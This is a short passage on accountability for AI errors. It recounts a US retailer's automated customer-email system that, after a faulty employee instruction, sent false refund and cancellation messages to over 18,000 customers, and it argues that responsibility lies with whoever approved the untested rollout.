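Sometimes the fault is inside the company. *Entrepreneur* describes a large American retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. A mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. Retraining the model wouldn't have helped, and the employee who wrote the instructions was the obvious person to blame.

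But somebody had also allowed an employee to connect an untested system to the whole customer list. A trial with 50 customers might have caught the mistake. Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". By that standard, the retailer should first question whoever decided the system could email 18,000 people without a trial.
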